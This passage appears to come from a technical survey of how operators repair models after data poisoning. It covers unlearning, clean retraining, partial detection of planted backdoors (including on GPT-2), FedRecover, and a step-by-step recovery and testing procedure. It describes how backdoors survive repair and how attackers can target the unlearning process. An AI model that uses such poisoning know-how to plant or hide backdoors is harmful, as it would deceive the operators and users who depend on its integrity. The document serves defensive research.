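| Further clean training, ten passes | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Further clean training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Resetting the last layers and retraining them | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

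At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, ten passes over the clean data recovered about 87% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Some of the other methods did more harm than the attack. Gradient ascent, which is meant to reverse what the model learned from the poisoned examples, left the model no more accurate than random guessing, so a badly chosen repair can itself cause an availability violation.

Clean training did much worse against a targeted attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues altered 1.5% of the photographs to make the network misclassify particular test images. Clean training kept overall accuracy close to that of a retrained model, but the network typically still misclassified those images. No method they tested removed every kind of poison. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poison on ResNet-18 but not on GPT-2, a language model they trained to judge film reviews.

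They suggest two reasons for these failures, and experiments on linear models supported both. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary ones, so reversing the change takes more training than the budget allows. Poisoned examples also move the model in a direction that training on clean examples hardly affects. Broad damage may be easier to repair than damage to a single target because the model gets many clean examples wrong and each of them helps to correct it, while few clean examples affect a single target.

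Checking whether unlearning has worked is difficult too. The usual test looks for unusually low loss on the deleted examples, a sign that the model still remembers them. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a more sensitive test that uses harmless poison. They added a faint random pattern ξ to some training images, recorded each pattern, and after unlearning calculated

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

for each image. Here g describes how the model's loss changes with the pixels of the original image, and ε is the strength of the pattern. If no influence remains, the values average about zero. Most methods did well on the usual test, but this one showed that none had fully removed the influence of the deleted images.

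More recent studies also give mixed results. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the operator had identified all the poison. One method could handle 2,500 mislabelled photographs but lost accuracy when it had to unlearn 5,000.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent more cautiously to models that summarise text. The method takes at most 50 small steps and measures summary quality on 500 clean texts after every ten steps. If quality falls below 95% of its original level, it restores the previous saved version of the model. Unlearning about 1,000 poisoned examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and barely reduced quality. The check limits damage to the model, but it cannot show that the poison's effect has gone.

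An attacker can also target the repair. Some unlearning methods make an approximate correction and retrain fully only when the estimated error becomes too large. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Marchant and colleagues designed poisoned data that pushes the estimated error over this limit when the operator deletes the data. The operator then has to retrain more often, so unlearning saves less computation.

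### When the operator finds only part of the poison

Operators will rarely find every poisoned example. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when operators find between 10% and 100% of the poison. In one experiment, they planted a backdoor by adding a small white patch to 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, 1% of the training data, and giving them a wrong label. In another, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs.

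Retraining without the identified poison had no effect on the backdoor when the researchers had found less than 80% of the poison. The backdoor survived even at 80%, when only 100 poisoned photographs remained. With the mislabeled cats and dogs, accuracy improved steadily as the researchers found more of the wrong labels. An operator can therefore repair the damage from wrong labels gradually, but a backdoor may keep working until nearly all of its poison is gone. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise rejects retraining as the standard of success when unidentified poison may remain.

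One unlearning method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues had found only 10% of the poison. It shrinks the parameters that matter far more for the identified poison than for the rest of the data, which suits a backdoor that depends on a few parameters. It did not reduce the model's confusion between cats and dogs, probably because that damage involved many parameters. It also lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 photographs by about 9 points, from 90.5%. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy in their tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

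Another approach is to use the known poison to find the rest. In an experiment in *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), the defender knew 45 poisoned photographs in a training set of 45,000 and had to find about 405 others. Removing the 675 most suspicious photographs eliminated 97% of the remaining poison, along with about 280 clean photographs. A stricter rule, which did not require knowing the amount of poison, caught 90% and removed no clean photographs. After retraining, the backdoor worked about 1% of the time under either rule, and accuracy was about 93%.

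The stricter rule left about 39 poisoned photographs in the data, so leaving a small number can be harmless. This is consistent with retraining having failed when 100 remained, although the experiments used different networks. However, both backdoors were simple. Goel and colleagues warn that an operator with only a few examples of well-hidden poison may be unable to find the rest.

### Recovery in federated learning

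In federated learning, retraining from scratch requires every participant to repeat all their work. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) moves most of this work to the server. It does not rely on rolling the model back to a version from before the attack, because the server may not know in which round the attack started.

During the original training, the server stores the shared model and every participant's proposed change in each round. Once it has identified the hostile participants, it removes them and starts again from the initial model. It then estimates what each remaining participant would now propose:

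new change ≈ old change + H × (new model − old model)

Here H approximates how the participant's proposals vary with the model. The errors in these estimates build up, so the server requests real changes in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also requests them whenever an estimate is suspiciously large. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires real changes in about 220 rounds, or 11%.

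In one test, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor that worked every time in a model that recognises digits. After recovery with FedRecover, the backdoor worked 1% of the time and the model's error rate was 7%. Retraining from scratch gave the same results, but FedRecover saved participants 88% of the work on average. FedRecover also repaired broad damage. It usually matched retraining even when the server had missed some of the hostile participants, but with plain averaging it did worse once the server had missed 40% or more.

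Further training at the server was less dependable. It needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover on the digits, and it did much worse when those examples were atypical of the participants' data.

FedRecover's main drawback is the amount of storage it needs. Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 terabytes for a million participants who each take part in 100 rounds with a small image model. The stored records could also expose participants' private information if someone later broke into the server. The experiments covered small models and at most 100 participants, so they do not show how well the method would work for a large language model.

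### A recovery procedure and its tests

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Stop retraining, block the route the attacker used, and keep copies of the current model and data for the investigation.
2. Put a saved model from before the attack back into service. If its date is uncertain, test it first and have people check important decisions.
3. Use the known poison to search for more. Then have people inspect a random sample of the remaining data.
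4. Discard or relabel everything that the damaged model selected or labelled.
5. Retrain from scratch if possible. If that costs too much, further training on clean data is a reasonable repair for broad damage. Use unlearning only if a test can confirm that the harmful behaviour has gone.
6. Test the repaired model for both violations, and again after the next retraining, in case poison remains in storage.
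7. Run the repaired model on inputs that arrived during the attack, such as messages in the spam folder. Tell users about the repair so that they can switch the system back on.

In step 3, the operator can use a simple rule to decide how many items to inspect. If people check n random items and find no poison, the operator can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the data is still poisoned. Finding none in 3,000 photographs gives a limit of 0.1%, or 45 in a set of 45,000, which is close to the number that proved harmless above. The rule works only if the people checking can recognise the poison.

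Restored accuracy on a trusted test set is good evidence that an availability violation is over. The operator should count false positives and false negatives separately in this test, and should also confirm that people are using the system again.

After an integrity violation, restored accuracy is weak evidence that the model has been repaired. Pawelczyk and colleagues restored accuracy through further training, but the model still gave wrong answers on the targets. The operator has to test for the behaviour that the attacker wanted, using the target itself, similar inputs, or ordinary inputs with the trigger added. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", likewise treats the disappearance of the induced behaviour as the standard for removing poison. If the model correctly answers 300 varied inputs with the trigger, the backdoor probably works less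 than 1% of the time on inputs of that kind.

An operator who doesn't know the target or trigger can train a second model on only the data from before the attack, then have people check the inputs on which the two models disagree. Some disagreements will reflect real changes since that data was collected, and the comparison can still miss a backdoor.
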